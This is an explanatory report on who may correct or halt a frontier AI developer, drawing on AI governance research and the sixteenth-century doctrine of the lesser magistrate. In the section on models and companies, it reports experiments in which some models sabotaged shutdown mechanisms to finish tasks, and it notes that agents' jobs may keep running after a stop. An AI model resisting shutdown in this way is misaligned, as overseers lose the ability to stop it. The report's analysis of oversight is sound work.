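# When overseers may correct or halt a frontier AI developer

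## What it means to correct or halt an AI developer

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached at the time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Overseers are the many people and institutions with a recognised role in checking such a company, from its own engineers to the European Union. Deciding which overseers may make a developer change course or stop, on what conditions and by what steps, involves law and political theory as much as engineering. Similar questions arose long before AI. Sixteenth-century writers argued over whether lesser office-holders might resist a king, and regulators of banks, aircraft and medicines later had to settle how far they could go against a dangerous firm.

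A correction makes a developer change its conduct while it continues to operate. A halt stops a training run, an internal use, a release or a running service, either temporarily or permanently. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts two American road-vehicle cases that show the difference. The federal safety regulator's recall of two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature was a correction, because the company sent out a software update with new alerts and restrictions and every car stayed on the road. California imposed a halt when it suspended Cruise's permits after one of the company's driverless taxis dragged a pedestrian.

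### The model and the company

Halting a model is different from halting a company's conduct. Someone can halt a model by cutting its power, blocking access to it or revoking its credentials (the passwords and digital keys that let it use other services). Halting a company's conduct means giving people a binding order, such as not to start a training run or release a model. Either can succeed while the other fails. A company may switch off a dangerous model and train its successor the next month, or it may obey an order to close a service and find that scheduled jobs set up by its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks through software tools) are still running.

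In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction between technical and institutional control. People have technical control if they can monitor, constrain or stop a system. Institutional control requires identifiable people with the information, authority, independence and time to decide that they should. Anthropic's published rules and Microsoft AI's draft code both forbid their models to resist shutdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues think this is the right rule for the models, but it does not settle who has the power to shut a model down or who is accountable for failing to do so.

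An overseer also can't assume that a halt will work technically. Perez reviews experiments in which Schlatter and colleagues ran thirteen models through more than 100,000 trials. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. The scenarios were artificial, and nobody knows how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Perez concludes that a stop has to rely on controls that the agent cannot alter. A model's output does nothing until an ordinary program executes it, and people can stop that program whatever the model produces.

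### Four things to stop

Training is the earliest of the four. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) separates the capacity to restrict training from the capacities to restrict post-training (later rounds that alter a trained model) and inference (running the model). All three depend heavily on control of specialised chips. Barnett and colleagues rate periodic inspections of data centres as technically ready, while chips that could enforce limits themselves do not yet have working prototypes. Once a dangerous model exists, a ban on training comes too late and the overseer has to restrict the model's use.

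That use usually begins inside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) defines internal deployment as the deployment of AI systems within the companies that develop them, and expects the most advanced systems to run there first. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts AI developers with drug companies, which must give the US Food and Drug Administration their trial protocols before testing starts. An AI developer's internal use gives outsiders no comparable signal, so they depend on what the company chooses to disclose. The law may still cover internal use, since *AI Behind Closed Doors* found that most of the definitions of "deploy" it examined could include more than public or commercial release.

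A company can release a model by selling access to it, which the company can withdraw later, or by publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Once the weights are published, anyone can keep a copy, and no order to the developer will retrieve it. Overseers therefore have to halt this kind of release before it happens.

A running service is the hardest of the four to stop cleanly, because customers depend on it and an agent's effects may persist in other people's systems. An order restricting a service can also affect users it did not target. In June 2026, a US order against foreign access led Anthropic to withdraw two models from everyone.

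### Who the overseers are

Staff are often the first to see a problem but have the least formal power over it. They can warn, refuse work, resign or report to someone outside the company. Executives can stop any of the four activities on their own authority, but they also answer for the company's revenue. The board of directors can overrule the executives and dismiss the chief executive. Some developers also have trustees, whose main power is over who sits on the board. Investors can withhold money and sometimes vote, but Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that they more often reward speed than caution.

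Outside the developer, independent evaluators test its models or controls and report what they find, but they have no power to stop anything. State agencies in the United States enforce state statutes, and those on AI have so far mainly concerned reporting, assessment and disclosure. Federal agencies in many industries can issue emergency orders that take effect immediately, with a hearing afterwards, but for AI they have had to rely on powers from other fields, such as export control. Courts can order a stop when a claimant or an agency asks for one, and can cancel a stop that an agency has ordered. Legislatures create these public powers and can narrow or remove them. The European Union makes binding rules for companies that want to sell in its market. Its AI Act requires a means of interrupting high-risk systems and requires organisations to stop using them temporarily in some circumstances.

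On paper, many bodies have a role in overseeing AI developers. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the ability to build AI systems, the ability to check them and the authority to stop them belong to different groups, with no structure connecting them. They want a supervisor, an outside body that continuously examines a firm and can give it binding orders.

### Power, authority and legitimacy

*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) adopts an account on which one party has power over another if it can get the other to do what it would not otherwise do. Anyone who can cut off the electricity to a developer's data centre has power over that developer in this sense. Authority also involves a claim to the right to command. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes a de facto authority, whose commands people generally obey because enough of them think it has this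 right, from an authority that actually has it. Legitimacy is the quality that gives an overseer the right to use its power.

The right to correct or halt a developer can be understood descriptively, as a right people accept, or normatively, as one they ought to accept. Weber (1919), in *Politics as a Vocation*, used the descriptive sense, taking "legitimate" to mean "considered to be legitimate". He asked why people obey, and found three grounds besides fear, hope and interest: long custom, devotion to an exceptional leader, and belief in the validity of legal rules. A regulator's order rests on the third, while a founder's hold over staff may rest partly on the second. Weber's sense helps to predict whether people will obey an order, but it cannot settle whether the order deserves obedience.

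Joseph Raz's normative account of legitimate authority is among the most influential. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz describes the problem as how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another's. His answer is the normal justification thesis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) sets out. It holds that an authority is legitimate if its subjects would better comply with the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. Its directives then replace some of the subjects' own reasons rather than being weighed alongside them. A developer already has reason not to endanger the public. If competition distorts its judgement of the danger, it may act on that reason better by deferring to an outside body that is not under the same pressure.

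A developer usually knows more about its models than the outside body overseeing it, but this is less of an obstacle than it seems. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, notes that administrative law already governs agencies more expert than the legislatures that create them and the courts that review them. Legislatures and courts manage this by setting what the agencies may decide and by what process. Under Raz's thesis, authority is also limited in scope. An agency may be the better judge of whether a release is safe but have no authority over whom the company hires.

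Lazar demands more than Raz's test does about who chose the overseer. He argues that those who exercise power must use it for justified ends (the "what" standard), by proper procedures (the "how" standard), and with the authority to do so (the "who" standard). His example is the contact-tracing system that Apple and Google built during the COVID-19 pandemic. The companies decided for everyone how to weigh privacy against public health. Lazar argues that even if they weighed the two well, the decision belonged to the health authorities of democratic states.

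Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, applies the descriptive sense of legitimacy to AI governance. People subject to an AI system may reject its makers' right to set the rules, even if the system performs well and is safe. Abiri calls for rule-making in institutions that the public already recognises (integration), reasons in a form that the public can follow (familiarity), and impartial review of decisions (contestation). Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's moderation of posts, shows the limit of private substitutes. It can make the moderation fairer, but it cannot justify Meta's power to set the rules.

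Abiri and Lazar aim these arguments mainly at those who build and deploy AI. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), Lazar asks on what basis AI labs consider themselves democratically authorised to pursue such a disruptive technology. The same arguments apply to anyone who would stop them. An agency, trustee or employee who objects to a developer does not gain a good claim to power just because the developer's own claim is weak.

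### Four questions about any stop

Perez treats a kill switch as one component of an institution. For any such institution, he asks what people can technically stop, who may stop it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. He compares the answers across four technologies.

| | Escalator | Chemical plant | Railway | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can people stop? | The whole machine, at once and usually safely | The process, in a set order; an abrupt stop is itself dangerous | One train, with effects on the trains around it | One part at a time; the rest may run on, and the system may work around the stop |
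| Who may stop it? | Anyone present | Qualified operators, agencies, courts | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers validate it | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator can each stop a part, and none can stop the whole |
| What evidence suffices? | A visible hazard | Readings beyond a preset threshold | Triggers that a rulebook sets for each role | Largely the firm's own judgement, on evidence that the system can corrupt |
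| Whose knowledge counts? | Any bystander's | Certified experts' and regulators' | Passengers' and railway staff's | Fragments that developer, deployer and user hold separately |

The last column contains Perez's main thesis. With AI agents, the body with legal authority to stop a system may lack the technical means, the first to recognise the danger may have neither the authority nor the means, and the company that profits from the system may have the means but little desire to use them. A better off switch would fix only the problem in the first row.

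### Conditions for a justified halt

A halt can be unjust even when all four questions have clear answers. The following conditions test whether a particular correction or halt is justified. The list is this report's own, drawn from the sources that later sections describe.

- Legal basis: a law, charter or contract already gives the overseer the power it uses.
- The right office: the decision belongs to this overseer, or those to whom it belongs cannot or will not act.
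- Sufficient evidence: the facts meet a standard that others can check.
- Necessity: no milder measure would deal with the danger in time.
- Proportion: the harm that the measure prevents outweighs the harm that it causes.
- A hearing: the developer can answer the case, beforehand if time allows and promptly afterwards if not.
- Independent review: someone other than the overseer can uphold, change or cancel the measure.
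- Impartiality: the overseer would treat any other developer in the same way on the same facts.
- Conditions for resumption: the developer knows what it must show before halted work may start again.

Parts of this are familiar from political theory. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) draws on four principles that the legal scholar Mattias Kumm proposed for authority beyond the state: legality, subsidiarity (leaving a decision at the lowest level that can handle it), participation and accountability, and the protection of fundamental rights. Legality corresponds roughly to a legal basis, and subsidiarity to the right office. Evidence and resumption have no direct counterpart in Kumm's principles, but anyone who has to ground an aircraft and later let it fly again can hardly avoid dealing with both.

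### The two errors

An overseer can fail to stop something it should have stopped, or stop something it should have left alone. Perez illustrates both with the red button beside an escalator. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. A few tried to help, but nobody pressed the marked button until a transit employee stopped the machine at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

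Anyone can also make the opposite error and press the button for no good reason, and a sudden stop can throw riders down the steps. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. Making a button easier to notice makes both rescue and misuse more likely. After McCluskey's death, Boston's transit authority ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July 2026, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

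Failing to halt and halting needlessly both do more harm when the subject is an AI developer, and both errors are harder to recognise, even afterwards. Perez's study of AI incidents found no stop in roughly four out of five, though in some of those nobody could have made one. A developer that halts alone may lose years of work and its place at the frontier while its rivals carry on, and Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that its halt may leave the world no safer.

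Most of the nine conditions guard against wrongful stops, and two of them can also help prevent inaction. When the right office is named in advance, someone knows that the decision is theirs. A trigger, the evidence or event on which an overseer acts, can be written to require action as well as permit it.

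## Lesser magistrates against their superiors, 1530–1614

Protestant lawyers and theologians of the sixteenth century developed the doctrine of the lesser magistrate to settle who might stop an emperor, and on what grounds. A magistrate then meant anyone who held public power, from a king down to a town councillor. A lesser magistrate had public duties of his own but stood under a higher ruler. The doctrine allowed him to resist that ruler, by force if necessary, where a private person could only refuse to obey and take the consequences.

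The argument began in the Holy Roman Empire, a union of princely territories and self-governing cities in central Europe under an elected emperor. In 1529 the imperial diet, the Empire's assembly, withdrew its toleration of Martin Luther's followers. In 1530 the emperor, Charles V, rejected the statement of belief they presented to him at Augsburg. The princes and cities that had adopted Luther's reforms now had reason to expect an attack.

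They also had a difficulty with scripture, because in Romans 13 Paul tells Christians to submit to the governing authorities, since God has appointed them, and warns that whoever resists them resists God. Luther took this strictly and held that a Christian should refuse an order to sin but accept the punishment without fighting back. As late as March 1530 he gave the same advice to the Elector of Saxony, one of the seven princes who chose the emperor.

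### The jurists' argument

The elector's lawyers argued differently. Rowley and van der Tol write in *A Global Sourcebook in Protestant Political Thought, Volume I* that one of the lawyers' arguments rested on the obligations princes and emperor had to each other. The lawyers therefore had to ask whether a prince still owed obedience to an emperor who broke his obligations.

Another argument came from the rules about judges in Roman and church law. A judge has power only within his jurisdiction. He stops acting as a judge if he proceeds with a case after one party has appealed, or takes up a matter outside his jurisdiction, and the harm he threatens is both notorious and irreparable. The injured party may then resist him like any other attacker. The Protestants had appealed to a general council of the Church, and the jurists held that the emperor had no jurisdiction over faith in any case.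 If he enforced a religion by arms, he would be acting as a private person, and the law allowed people to repel unlawful force with force.

The premise that power belongs to the office, not the person, was already old. Raath (2023), in *Middeleeuse ampsperspektiewe en die ontwikkeling van die Protestantse versetleer*, traces it to Manegold of Lautenbach, who wrote against the emperor Henry IV in the eleventh century. Manegold compared a bad king to a swineherd whose master dismisses him for losing the pigs.

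In October 1530 Luther, his colleague Philip Melanchthon and several other theologians accepted the jurists' conclusion. They had always told people to obey the civil law, and the jurists had now informed them that this law permitted resistance in some situations. They explained that they had taught against resistance because "we were unaware that this right has been granted by the government's own laws". They did not admit to having misread Paul. The change was convenient for princes who expected a war, but because the right rested on the Empire's law, it belonged only to those to whom that law gave it, and the theologians were still not persuaded that commoners had it.

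The following year, the Lutheran princes and cities formed an armed alliance, the Schmalkaldic League. Its founding agreement, which Rowley and van der Tol reprint, commits the members to defence and self-preservation alone. They declared that they intended nothing against the emperor and that each would accept the law's judgement in other matters.

Luther later went much further. In a disputation of 1539 he used the Beerwolf, a werewolf of German folk tales, as a figure for a ruler who overturns the whole moral order beneath the law rather than only breaking the law. He argued that anyone could resist such a ruler and even kill him. On this argument, resistance requires no jurisdiction or appeal, and a peasant has the same right to resist as a prince.

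### Magdeburg and the four degrees of injury

Charles defeated the League in April 1547. On 15 May 1548 he issued the Augsburg Interim, a law that required Protestant territories to restore most Catholic doctrine and worship. Many gave in, and Melanchthon looked for a compromise. Magdeburg, a heavily walled city on the Elbe, refused and took in pastors who had fled from elsewhere. On 13 April 1550 its clergy published the *Magdeburg Confession*, a defence of the city's stand. Scholars commonly credit it to Nicholas von Amsdorf, the city's pastor and a close friend of Luther (Kearney 2016, *Introduction to the Magdeburg Confession with an Appeal to The LC-MS*).

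The pastors read Romans 13 as a definition of a ruler. Paul writes that rulers are a terror to evil works and not to good ones. They argue that someone who punishes good works and honours evil ones no longer fits that description, so resisting him in those acts is not resisting anything God appointed. They add that whoever resists must do so "in his own station, as a matter of his calling". Whitford (2005), in *From Speyer to Magdeburg*, credits them with combining several existing strands of resistance theory into a new reading of Romans 13.

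They also argued that when a superior dismisses a lesser magistrate who refuses to take part in a crime and appoints someone more willing, the dismissal itself proves that the superior now promotes evil. Without this step, an emperor could easily have defeated the doctrine by removing every official who stood up to him.

The pastors held that only some wrongs justified resistance. They distinguished four degrees of injury so that nobody could turn "any injury we choose into an opportunity to disturb our superiors" (translation reprinted in The Aquila Report's *The Magdeburg Confession and Resistance Theory*). Kearney summarises the response they attached to each degree.

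The first degree is harm that a ruler causes through his own vices, such as adultery. The lesser magistrate may respectfully urge him to change. Beyond that, the magistrate should cover the ruler's faults, as Shem and Japheth covered their father Noah when he lay drunk and naked.

At the second degree the ruler unjustly uses the sword against one person or a small group. The pastors leave the decision to the lesser magistrate's conscience. He may resist if he believes he must, but they urge him to suffer the wrong, even to the point of death, if he can do so without sin. An extract in Rowley and van der Tol similarly permits resistance to a much larger wrong. If a ruler makes unjust war on his subjects in breach of his oath, they may resist, but God does not command it, so bloodshed alone did not make resistance a duty.

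The third degree is when the superior orders the lesser magistrate himself to do something sinful. He can no longer suffer in silence, because complying would make him guilty too, so he has to refuse. The pastors are cautious about going further than refusal. His resistance must not lead him into other sins, and he must judge the case accurately, or he risks becoming a tyrant himself.

The fourth degree is an attack on law and right as such. *The Magdeburg Confession and Resistance Theory* (Muehlenberg, 2024) quotes the passage, in which tyrants persecute "their right itself" more than the persons of magistrates and subjects, using guile and arms as a deliberate and persistent policy rather than in a fit of rage. At this degree, the lesser magistrate must resist. The pastors imagine an emperor who abolishes marriage, orders that all wives and daughters be prostituted, and punishes refusal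 with death. They argue that nobody of sound mind would doubt that even the lowest magistrate ought to use whatever power he had to curb such an emperor. They thought the Interim was worse, because it did to souls what the imaginary law did to bodies.

The degrees therefore depend more on what the ruler attacks than on how many people he hurts. A murderous ruler may remain at the second degree, while one who sets out to abolish a people's right to live lawfully reaches the fourth before any killing starts. Placing the Interim at the fourth degree depended on believing that it suppressed the true religion, which Catholics did not accept. The pastors knew this, and wrote that they hardly expected to convince Catholics and mainly wanted to settle the doubts of their own side.

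### What else the pastors argued

Their second argument starts from Christ's instruction to render to Caesar what is Caesar's and to God what is God's. Caesar has no claim to what belongs to God or to somebody else, and by demanding it under threat of death he may forfeit things that were properly his. They compare him to a father who brings scoundrels home to prostitute his wife and daughters. The women normally owe him obedience, but if they have no other way to protect themselves they will drive him off with stones. Because the women hold no office, the example would justify resistance by anyone acting in self-defence, not only by lesser magistrates.

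The third argument is historical. Its best example is the Roman emperor Trajan, who handed an officer a sword and told him to use it for Trajan if his commands were just and against him if they were not. This matches the doctrine exactly, because a superior acknowledges that his subordinate's loyalty is conditional. Other listed cases fit less well. Ordinary people rather than officials rescued Jonathan from King Saul, and Constantine fought Licinius as a fellow emperor, not his subordinate.

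The pastors nevertheless left the decision to use force to officials. They held that a private person should pray, refuse sinful orders, and petition the nearest lawful authority, and should take up arms only when a lesser magistrate called. They feared a repeat of 1525, when the preacher Thomas Müntzer joined a peasant revolt that ended in slaughter, and they took care to distance themselves from him. They even said they would have preferred to keep their teaching hidden, since others might use it to justify war while gentler remedies remained.

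The last part of the *Confession* condemns without reservation those who helped the emperor, and equally those who waited to see who would win. The pastors believed that a magistrate who could have protected people but failed to do so shared the guilt for what happened to them.

Magdeburg made limited demands of the emperor. Its pastors complained that he had condemned the city on hearsay without a proper hearing. They pointed out that he allowed Jews to keep their religion, and promised that he would have no better citizens than the Lutherans if he treated them the same way. They always acknowledged his authority in civil affairs and never proposed to depose him.

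The Aquila Report dates the siege of Magdeburg from October 1550 to 4 November 1551. Maurice of Saxony, a Lutheran prince who had sided with Charles in the earlier war, commanded the besiegers. He failed to take the city and made terms with it. Magdeburg submitted formally and kept its Lutheran worship. A few months later Maurice changed sides and marched against the emperor, and in 1555 the Peace of Augsburg allowed the Empire's rulers to choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their own lands. The outcome shows that a lesser magistrate's refusal could hold long enough to bring about a settlement. It doesn't prove the doctrine correct, because the city owed its survival to strong walls and Maurice's calculations at least as much as to good arguments.

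### Calvin's guardians of liberty

John Calvin, a French lawyer who became the leading reformer of Geneva, had already published a narrower version of the idea in his *Institutes of the Christian Religion* (1536). In most of the chapter on government, Calvin urges private people to obey wicked rulers as well as good ones. He writes that God may punish a tyrant, but private people are told only to obey and endure.

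Calvin then makes an exception for magistrates of the people, whom some states appoint to restrain kings (book IV, chapter 20, section 31 of the final edition). He gives the ephors of Sparta, the tribunes of Rome and the demarchs of Athens as ancient examples, and adds that the three estates of modern kingdoms (usually clergy, nobles and commoners) perhaps have the same power when they assemble. Such magistrates have a duty to oppose a violent king, not just permission. If they look away while the king oppresses the poor, they "fraudulently betray the liberty of the people", which God has appointed them to guard.

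The pastors of Magdeburg extended the duty to restrain a ruler to any magistrate, however low. Calvin attached it to offices that exist to check a king, so a mayor who managed streets and markets might not qualify. By writing "perhaps," he also left open whether any body then existing in France qualified. In the book's next and last section, he reminds all Christians that they must disobey a command to sin, though only the guardians have a duty to restrain the ruler.

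### Beza on three kinds of subject

On 24 August 1572 soldiers in Paris murdered Gaspard de Coligny, a leader of the Huguenots, the French Protestants. Troops and mobs killed thousands more over the following weeks in the St Bartholomew's Day Massacre. The soldiers had acted on royal orders, so Huguenots could no longer expect much from appealing to the king. Theodore Beza, Calvin's successor in Geneva, wrote a reply. The Genevan authorities, afraid of the French crown, refused to approve it, so he published it anonymously in 1574.

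Beza argues in *The Rights of Magistrates over their Subjects* that peoples existed before rulers and made rulers for the people's good, just as a guardian exists for the sake of the ward. He holds that a people accepts a king on conditions, written or unwritten, and that what a subject may do when the king breaks them depends on the subject's position.

Beza holds that private persons may refuse to obey, as the Roman jurist Papinian did when he let the emperor Caracalla kill him rather than defend Caracalla's murder of his own brother. If a ruler forbids something that God commands, such as helping a neighbour in danger, the subject must go on doing it. But a private person may not answer a lawful ruler's violence with violence. He may emigrate, or stay and endure it. Beza reasons that the people as a whole publicly accepted the ruler, and an individual has no more right to cancel that agreement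 alone than to walk out of a private contract that has turned out badly.

Lesser magistrates have more freedom because of how they hold their posts. Beza means officers of the kingdom, such as governors, dukes, mayors and aldermen, and excludes the king's household staff, who serve his person. The king may confirm these officers, but their authority comes from the crown as an institution, so they stay in post when he dies. The king and the officers swear oaths to each other. He may discipline or remove an officer who breaks his oath, but only after hearing the case as the law prescribes. If the king openly breaks his own oath, the officers are still bound by theirs, which requires them to protect the people in their charge, with arms if they have no alternative.

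Beza then stops short of the German jurists' conclusion. He considers whether each subordinate may now treat the king as a private citizen and attack him as a public enemy, and answers that this would open a loophole for every kind of sedition. The lesser magistrate may not remove the king, but he may shield his own town or province from the king's violence until the proper body has dealt with the matter.

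That body is the estates, the assembly that represents the kingdom. Beza describes such institutions as "bridles and reins" on a supreme ruler. Those with the authority to choose a king also have the authority to dismiss him, so the estates may restrain, depose and punish a tyrant. Beza compares them to a general council of the Church, which many Catholics believed could depose a heretical pope.

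Officers in these positions may use force only if the tyranny is manifest and they have exhausted peaceful means. A ruler who leads a dissolute life, commits a crime, or taxes too heavily out of greed or extravagance is not yet a tyrant. Beza keeps the word for one who shows "persistent malice" in trying to overthrow the laws on which the kingdom rests, and who will not listen to warnings. Heidelblog's *Beza's Role in Developing Resistance Theory* (2013) lists the further caution that permissible resistance may still be inexpedient.

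If a tyrant prevents the estates from meeting or frightens their members into silence, Beza tells the lesser magistrates to jointly demand an assembly and protect their people in the meantime. Private persons may press the magistrates to do their duty, and must follow them once they act. If the tyrant still blocks the assembly, the "saner" part of the estates may ask the kingdom's allies for help. Beza does not explain how to recognise the saner part, so any determined faction could claim to be it.

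His conditions for resistance over religion, the immediate cause of the crisis, depend on law to a surprising degree. Where a ruler has always forbidden the true faith, subjects may not force him to change. They must worship as they can, and either bear persecution or leave. But if public authority has lawfully granted freedom of worship, the ruler may not cancel it alone, and he becomes a tyrant in the full sense if he tries. French kings had issued edicts of toleration for the Huguenots, so this rule covered them without giving every persecuted minority a right to fight.

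Beza's history is weaker than his constitutional reasoning. He claims that the French estates had always elected kings and could dismiss them, and he leaves out much of the evidence that the crown was simply inherited. Some of his precedents also show how little a legal check may achieve in practice. By his account, the estates that met at Tours in 1467 appointed about thirty guardians to direct Louis XI, and Louis soon got rid of them.

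### Two covenants and many officers

The *Vindiciae contra tyrannos* (1579), translated into English as *A Defense of Liberty Against Tyrants*, gave these ideas a tighter legal form. It appeared under the pen name Stephanus Junius Brutus, after the founder of the Roman republic. Historians usually attribute it to the Huguenot diplomat Philippe Duplessis-Mornay, his friend Hubert Languet, or both. Brutus first asks whether subjects must obey a prince who commands something against God's law, though he remarks that the question may seem superfluous because Christians all know the answer. The harder questions are who may do more than disobey, and why.

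Brutus bases this on two covenants. In the first, king and people together promise God that they will keep his law. Brutus models this promise on a loan with two borrowers, each liable for the whole amount if the other defaults. A people that lets its king destroy true religion therefore breaks its own promise and cannot plead that the fault was his.

The second covenant is between the king and the people, with God as witness. The people ask the king whether he will rule justly and according to the laws. He promises unconditionally that he will, and they then promise to obey him for as long as he does. If he breaks his promise, they are no longer bound by theirs. The first covenant deals with a king who attacks religion, and the second extends the argument to a king who oppresses the commonwealth for any other reason.

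Brutus himself asks whether this means the whole multitude, that many-headed beast, should rush in and take charge. He replies that a people acts through its officers. By "the people" he means the assembly of the estates and the magistrates whom the people have set beside the king to restrain him. Each of these officers is below the king, but together they stand above him because they represent the body that made him king.

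A single officer may still act for the place in his care. Brutus cites the biblical town of Libnah, which withdrew from King Jehoram after he abandoned God. A city or province may shut its gates to a tyrant in the same way, even if the rest of the kingdom submits.

A private individual has no such power. The covenants bind the people as a body, and nobody made the individual answerable for the kingdom or authorised him to use force on its behalf. He owes God his own obedience, so he must refuse to sin, and may have to flee or suffer for it. He may fight only when an officer summons him. The main exception Brutus recognises is for a usurper who seizes power without title. Any citizen may repel him as he would a robber, because the usurper has no covenant with anybody.

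### Estates and ephors

The Dutch provinces soon did something very like this. On 26 July 1581 the States General, an assembly of estates such as Beza's scheme required, declared that Philip II of Spain had forfeited his sovereignty over them. The text, which Rowley and van der Tol include, compares a prince to a shepherd who exists for his flock, much as Beza had. It says that most of the provinces received their prince on conditions that he swore to keep, and that humble petitions had failed to soften him. The States General concluded that subjects whose states authorised it might reject such a prince and lawfully choose another. This went further than Magdeburg, which had only asked Charles to leave its worship alone.

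Johannes Althusius, a German jurist, turned the emergency doctrine into a description of normal government. He published his *Politica* in 1603 and an enlarged edition in 1614, and from 1604 he was the chief legal officer of Emden, a Calvinist port that had long quarrelled with its count. In his account, people combine by agreement into families, guilds, cities, provinces and finally a realm. He places sovereignty in all the members of the realm jointly, not in any individual (extract in Rowley and van der Tol). He was arguing against the French jurist Jean Bodin, who held that sovereign power was perpetual and above the law.

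The ruler is therefore an agent. Althusius describes the ruler's appointment as a contract of mandate, under which, in Roman law, one person agrees to manage another's affairs. An agent who goes beyond his instructions acts without authority. The German jurists had used this premise as a defence in a crisis, but Althusius makes it an ordinary rule of the office.

Althusius relies on ephors to hold the ruler to his mandate. He borrows the name from Sparta and from a Greek word for overseer. The most important ephors in the Empire were the seven electors. The ephors choose the ruler, keep him within the limits of his office, supply a substitute if he dies or becomes incapable, and resist and remove him if he becomes a tyrant. They must also defend him and his lawful rights against anyone who attacks them. This last duty keeps the ephors from being a standing opposition party.

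Althusius lets a single ephor, his term for a lesser magistrate, defend his own province against a tyrant. A province may even leave the realm if its safety plainly requires it. But only the ephors acting together may remove the ruler. In a realm without ephors, their powers revert to the whole people, who vote in an orderly way by their customary groups.

### Conditions that these writers share

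The resister must hold a public office. Magdeburg's pastors accepted any magistrate and Calvin only those appointed to restrain kings, but none of these writers let a private person begin armed resistance to a lawful ruler. The later writers add that an office is public only if its holder owes his duty to the kingdom and the ruler cannot remove him at will. Otherwise the resister would be a servant disobeying his master. The office obliges its holder to resist as well as permitting it, because inaction that might be Christian patience in a private person is a betrayal when an officer has people in his charge.

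The wrong must be grave and evident. The jurists wrote of notorious and irreparable harm, the pastors of a deliberate and persistent attack on right itself, and Beza of tyranny beyond doubt. All exclude the ruler's private sins, and most exclude isolated injustices. The doctrine depends heavily on the wrong being evident, because this takes the place of a trial. If everyone can see what the ruler is doing, the officer is not really setting his own judgement above his superior's. But Protestants and Catholics could disagree about whether the same law destroyed the faith or restored it.

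Milder means come first unless the danger leaves no time. Beza borrows Cicero's example of a son whose father is trying to make himself tyrant. The son should beg him to stop, then reproach him, then threaten him. He should put the country's safety before his father's life only if the country is about to fall. The steps matter because a ruler who gives way to a petition or a rebuke has shown that he can still accept correction, and by Beza's test he is then no tyrant.

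Finally, resistance must be defensive. The lesser magistrate protects the people entrusted to him, leaves the throne to the estates, and still obeys the ruler in everything the wrong does not affect. This condition was hardest to keep when help came from abroad, since a neighbouring prince who sends an army may have plans of his own. Brutus considers it such a prince's duty to help an oppressed people. The prince may force the tyrant back within his proper limits, but he may not use the occasion to enlarge his own territory.

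## Who judges the superior: objections and constitutional answers

The resistance writers let an officer act once a ruler's tyranny was plain to everyone, but in practice the officer decided for himself whether it was plain. Rulers accused of tyranny usually denied it, and Jean Bodin, Thomas Hobbes and Immanuel Kant all argued that nobody could settle such a dispute without taking the ruler's place.

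### Bodin on undivided sovereignty

In *The six books of a common-weale*, published in French in 1576, Bodin defines a sovereign as someone who commands all others and whom nobody can command. Two princes of equal power therefore cannot both be sovereign in one state, since neither can command the other. By the same reasoning, a king is not sovereign if his magistrates may judge him.

For Bodin, what subjects may do to a tyrant depends on who holds sovereignty. He thinks the state belonged to the nobles or estates in Venice, ancient Sparta and the German Empire, and the ruler was only its first man. They could try him, or use force if they could not get justice otherwise. But he considers the kings of France, Spain and England sovereign in their own right. Their magistrates get their power from the king and lose it in his presence, so no court can try him, and subjects who may not try him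 can hardly have a right to attack him. They may disobey an order that breaks the law of God or nature, and they may flee, but they must suffer death rather than harm him.

Bodin replies to Calvin's passage on guardians of liberty that Calvin was describing states in which the people or the nobles were sovereign, and extended the point to modern assemblies only with a "possibly". He also cites Luther's advice to the German princes not to fight Charles V, without mentioning that Luther changed his mind. His better argument is that the princes acted without the rest of the Empire. He grants that the estates, not the emperor, held sovereignty there, but says a few members could not use it without the consent of the whole body or its majority.

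Bodin also distrusts the word "tyrant". He warns that people will apply it to any prince who taxes them, keeps a strong guard or executes conspirators, and that good princes will be killed as a result. The warning is fair, but his own test of who is sovereign is also open to dispute. Bodin placed the French king above the estates, Beza claimed the reverse, and Bodin names nobody who could decide the question.

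### Hobbes on private judgement and civil war

In *Leviathan*, published in 1651 as the English Civil War was ending and reprinted by Renascence Editions, Hobbes denies that a ruler makes any contract with his people. Subjects contract only with one another, to obey whatever person or assembly the majority chooses. Until they have a ruler they are only a crowd, and a crowd cannot be a party to a contract. On this account, the covenant between king and people in the *Vindiciae contra tyrannos* is impossible. Hobbes also calls the claim to a covenant with God an evident lie, because only God's lieutenant on earth, the sovereign, could make one.

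Suppose the ruler had made a promise anyway, and his subjects disagree about whether he has kept it. Hobbes observes that "there is in this case no judge to decide the controversy", so everyone goes back to protecting himself by his own strength, the condition people set up governments to escape. Appointing a judge over the ruler does not help, because a judge who can punish the sovereign is a new sovereign, who needs a third to punish him, and so on without end.

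Hobbes thinks private conscience does the same damage on a smaller scale. If subjects may test each command against their own opinion of right and wrong, each will obey only as far as he likes. He blames the Civil War on the belief that king, Lords and Commons shared power.

Hobbes answers the complaint that people under unlimited power will be miserable by saying that the worst a government does is hardly noticeable beside the horrors of civil war. This is the weakest part of his case, because several twentieth-century governments killed more of their own subjects than most civil wars do. The regress of judges is much harder to answer. It shows that someone must have the last word on any given question, but not that the same body must have it on every question. Later constitutions gave different bodies the last word on different questions.

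### Kant on a legal right to resist

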